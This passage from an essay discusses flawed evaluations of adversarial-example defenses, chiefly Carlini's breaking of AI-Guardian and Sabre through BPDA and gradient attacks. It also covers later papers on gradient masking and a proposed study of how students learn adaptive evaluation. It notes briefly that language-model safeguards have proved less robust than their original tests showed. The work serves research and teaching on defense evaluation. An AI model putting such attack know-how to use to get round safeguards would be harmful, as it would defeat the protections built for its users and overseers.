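| AI-Guardian | attacks succeed less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0 | 100% success, because the attacker can substitute any other image |
| AI-Guardian | attacks succeed less than 15% of the time after replacing the central 90% of the image | success almost every time, because that area holds nearly all of a digit |
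| AI-Guardian | success falls from 20% at a budget of 0.75 to under 10% at 1.0 | success never falls as the budget grows |
| Sabre | over 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 | at most 10% accuracy, because every image can become the same grey |
| Sabre | 83% accuracy on unaltered images, 94% under attack | at most 83% accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image alone |

(Carlini's paper on AI-Guardian concedes that the second result is not strictly impossible, because a model could in theory learn to ignore the center of every image.)

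The 2019 checklist covers most of these errors, and its checks for them don't require a clever new attack, so the two papers failed at the easy parts of evaluation.

Sabre's code is more informative about what its designers understood. The original evaluation applied BPDA to a step where it didn't belong. Removing BPDA let the attack use the step's real gradient, which broke the defense. The designers replied that they had released incomplete code, and sent a version with a rounding step that the paper had not described. The new evaluation left out BPDA where the attack needed it, and adding it with one line of code broke the defense again. The designers clearly knew of BPDA, but the code can't show whether they didn't know when to use it or made a programming mistake twice.

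AI-Guardian's designers released their source code, discussed the defense with Carlini and acknowledged that his attack worked. The exchange over Sabre was longer and less friendly. Sabre's designers attributed the higher accuracy under attack to the defense's removal of noise from images. They said they had left the new component out of the paper for lack of space, because it was not fundamental. Carlini answered that if the component was needed for security, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't, the defense was insecure.

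The designers then said the code needed another change to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got no details. He published the blog post on 6 May 2024. Three weeks later the designers sent new code with about 300 lines of changes, and he broke that version by disabling one line.

Carlini thinks the reviewers lacked either the ability or the time to do the work correctly. He doesn't know why such errors recur, but he guesses that people underestimate how hard it is to defend a classifier, so they don't think to consult an expert when they see an extraordinary claim. The blog post gives only his side of the dispute, but anyone can check the impossible figures.

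### Better evaluations, and the same mistakes

Some recent papers apply the 2018 lesson. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that clean an image by compressing and rebuilding it. One of them, Hyperprior, kept about 79% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 49% under a black-box version. A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is among the 2018 warning signs of obfuscated gradients. BPDA with a straight-through gradient lowered accuracy to 11%, and BPDA with a trained network standing in for the defense lowered it to 1%.

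Two other models, which rebuild more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same kinds of attack. The paper goes beyond reporting accuracy and tests whether gradient masking might also explain this result. For one of the models, attacks that used the true gradient usually did best or nearly best, as one would expect if the gradient were useful. The paper also reports that at a larger budget of 16/255, attacks that used the trained stand-in sometimes did better, so some masking may appear there.

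Gradient masking can also appear in networks with no designed defense, where someone who thinks of it as a flaw in defenses would have no reason to look for it. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), ordinary networks trained on voting data returned gradients of exactly zero under attack. As in defensive distillation, the cause was extreme confidence combined with limited floating-point precision. On another network, APGD's success did not rise steadily with the budget. The paper works around the problem with a modified DLR loss.

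Other texts use the terms but describe the method incorrectly. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), expands BPDA as "Backpropagation Through the Attack" and describes it as adding random noise to the image before taking the gradient, which is closer to EOT. A student who used the method described to attack a filter that rounds pixel values would average many gradients that were all zero.

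*Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison written to be accessible to students, is more careful. It uses both FGSM and PGD and treats simple filters as partial protection at most. Two standard attacks are not an adaptive evaluation, but the paper's caution suggests that at least the warning has spread.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the same evaluation error has occurred with safeguards for language models, some of which were less robust than the original tests indicated.

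### Why flawed papers say little about students

The AI-Guardian and Sabre cases do not establish that teaching has failed, because people who re-evaluate defenses usually pick ones they already suspect. Carlini wrote that hundreds of defenses appear every year. If 300 appeared in one year and critics broke the ten that looked weakest, the share with flawed evaluations could be anything from 3% to 100%. Re-evaluating a random sample of defense papers would make it possible to estimate that share, but it still would not measure what students had learned.

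A paper also doesn't show what its authors studied. They may never have taken a course on adversarial examples, and a course would not necessarily have helped. Only half of the twelve reading lists in the sample of syllabi included the 2018 attack paper. *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020) describes a course whose students try to get adversarial examples past detectors they built themselves, which is good practice in attacking. But the course also teaches input reconstruction and network distillation as countermeasures, four years after Carlini and Wagner broke distillation.

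Researchers can also know the lesson but fail to apply it. Designers have a stake in their own defense surviving, while a student loses nothing by breaking someone else's and gets a good grade for it. Researchers also face deadlines, and work that takes an experienced attacker a few hours could take a newcomer weeks. Either ignorance or haste could have caused the faulty line of code behind Sabre's first failure.

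Neither haste nor a bug fully explains why a paper would report an accuracy above 60% at a budget where 10% is the maximum. The authors and reviewers all had a chance to see the figure, and one of them should have recognized that it was impossible, because the guideline document had explained why five years earlier. The two cases show that publishing the advice was not enough to make the people involved use it, but not how common the failure is or whether a course would have prevented it.

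Rando and colleagues instead attribute slow progress to problems that have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. With an image classifier, an evaluator can state the attacker's budget as a number and count the wrong labels. A language model has no single task, and researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer and usually set no limit on what the attacker may write. Automatic searches often do worse than people at finding the worst inputs. Companies also change their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test. Someone who understood the 2018 study perfectly could still publish a misleading evaluation under these conditions.

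The paper discusses objections to its argument. One is that the field is finally working on real security problems, which were bound to be messier than small changes to images. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks and doubt that current evaluations could track any improvement.

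Rando and colleagues' argument does not explain the failures of AI-Guardian and Sabre, whose claims concerned small images and measurable budgets. They say that many evaluations of these simpler problems still lack rigor. But as more research moves to language models, a broken defense will be weaker evidence that its authors never learned how to evaluate defenses, because the evaluation will also have been harder.

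### A study that could measure learning

A direct test would be to give students a defense they have never seen, the code for its original evaluation and its claimed robust accuracy, and ask whether they believe the figure. Each student would need at least two defenses, one sound and one with a flaw that a standard attack suite misses. The table shows the results that four approaches would produce.

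| Student's approach | Verdict on the flawed defense | Verdict on the sound defense |
|---|---|---|
| believes the published figure | wrong | right |
| assumes that every defense is broken | right | wrong |
| runs AutoAttack and accepts the result | wrong | right |
| finds out why the attack fails and repairs it | right | right |

The organizers could look for material in the research defenses that Carlini and colleagues collected for AutoAdvExBench. They would have to rewrite these defenses or build new ones, since students could otherwise look up a published attack. The code should run from the start so that students don't spend an afternoon installing old libraries, which would reveal little about their judgment.

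Four hours would probably be enough to evaluate two small defenses. Students would first write down what they suspect and which experiment could prove them wrong, much as Wen and colleagues had students commit to a recommendation before running the scanner. At the end they would report a verdict, the lowest robust accuracy they reached and an explanation of any failed attack. Two graders who don't know which group a student belongs to would mark the explanations. The verdict and the explanation need separate scores, because a student can correctly answer "broken" for the wrong reason.

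Students would take one version of the test before the course and another after it. Half would start with version A and half with version B, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning. A comparison group is just as important, because students may improve just from having seen the format. An instructor could randomly choose half the class to study adaptive evaluation before the second test. The other half would spend the same hours running standard attacks and study adaptive evaluation after the test.

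The study would have to be larger than those described above. Suppose 30% of the comparison group judged both defenses correctly, compared with 60% of the students who had studied adaptive evaluation. The study would need about 42 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Few seminars are that big, so several universities would have to use the same test.

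Both groups should have the same AI assistant, since banning it would make the test less like real research. Students should then explain their verdicts in person without it.

The last part of the study should come six months to a year later, when students have forgotten the details of particular attacks. They could start with a shorter task, reviewing a mock paper on another subject in machine learning security that includes a figure showing 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The organizers wouldn't mention that anything was wrong. The students could then evaluate another unfamiliar defense, again with a fixed time limit.
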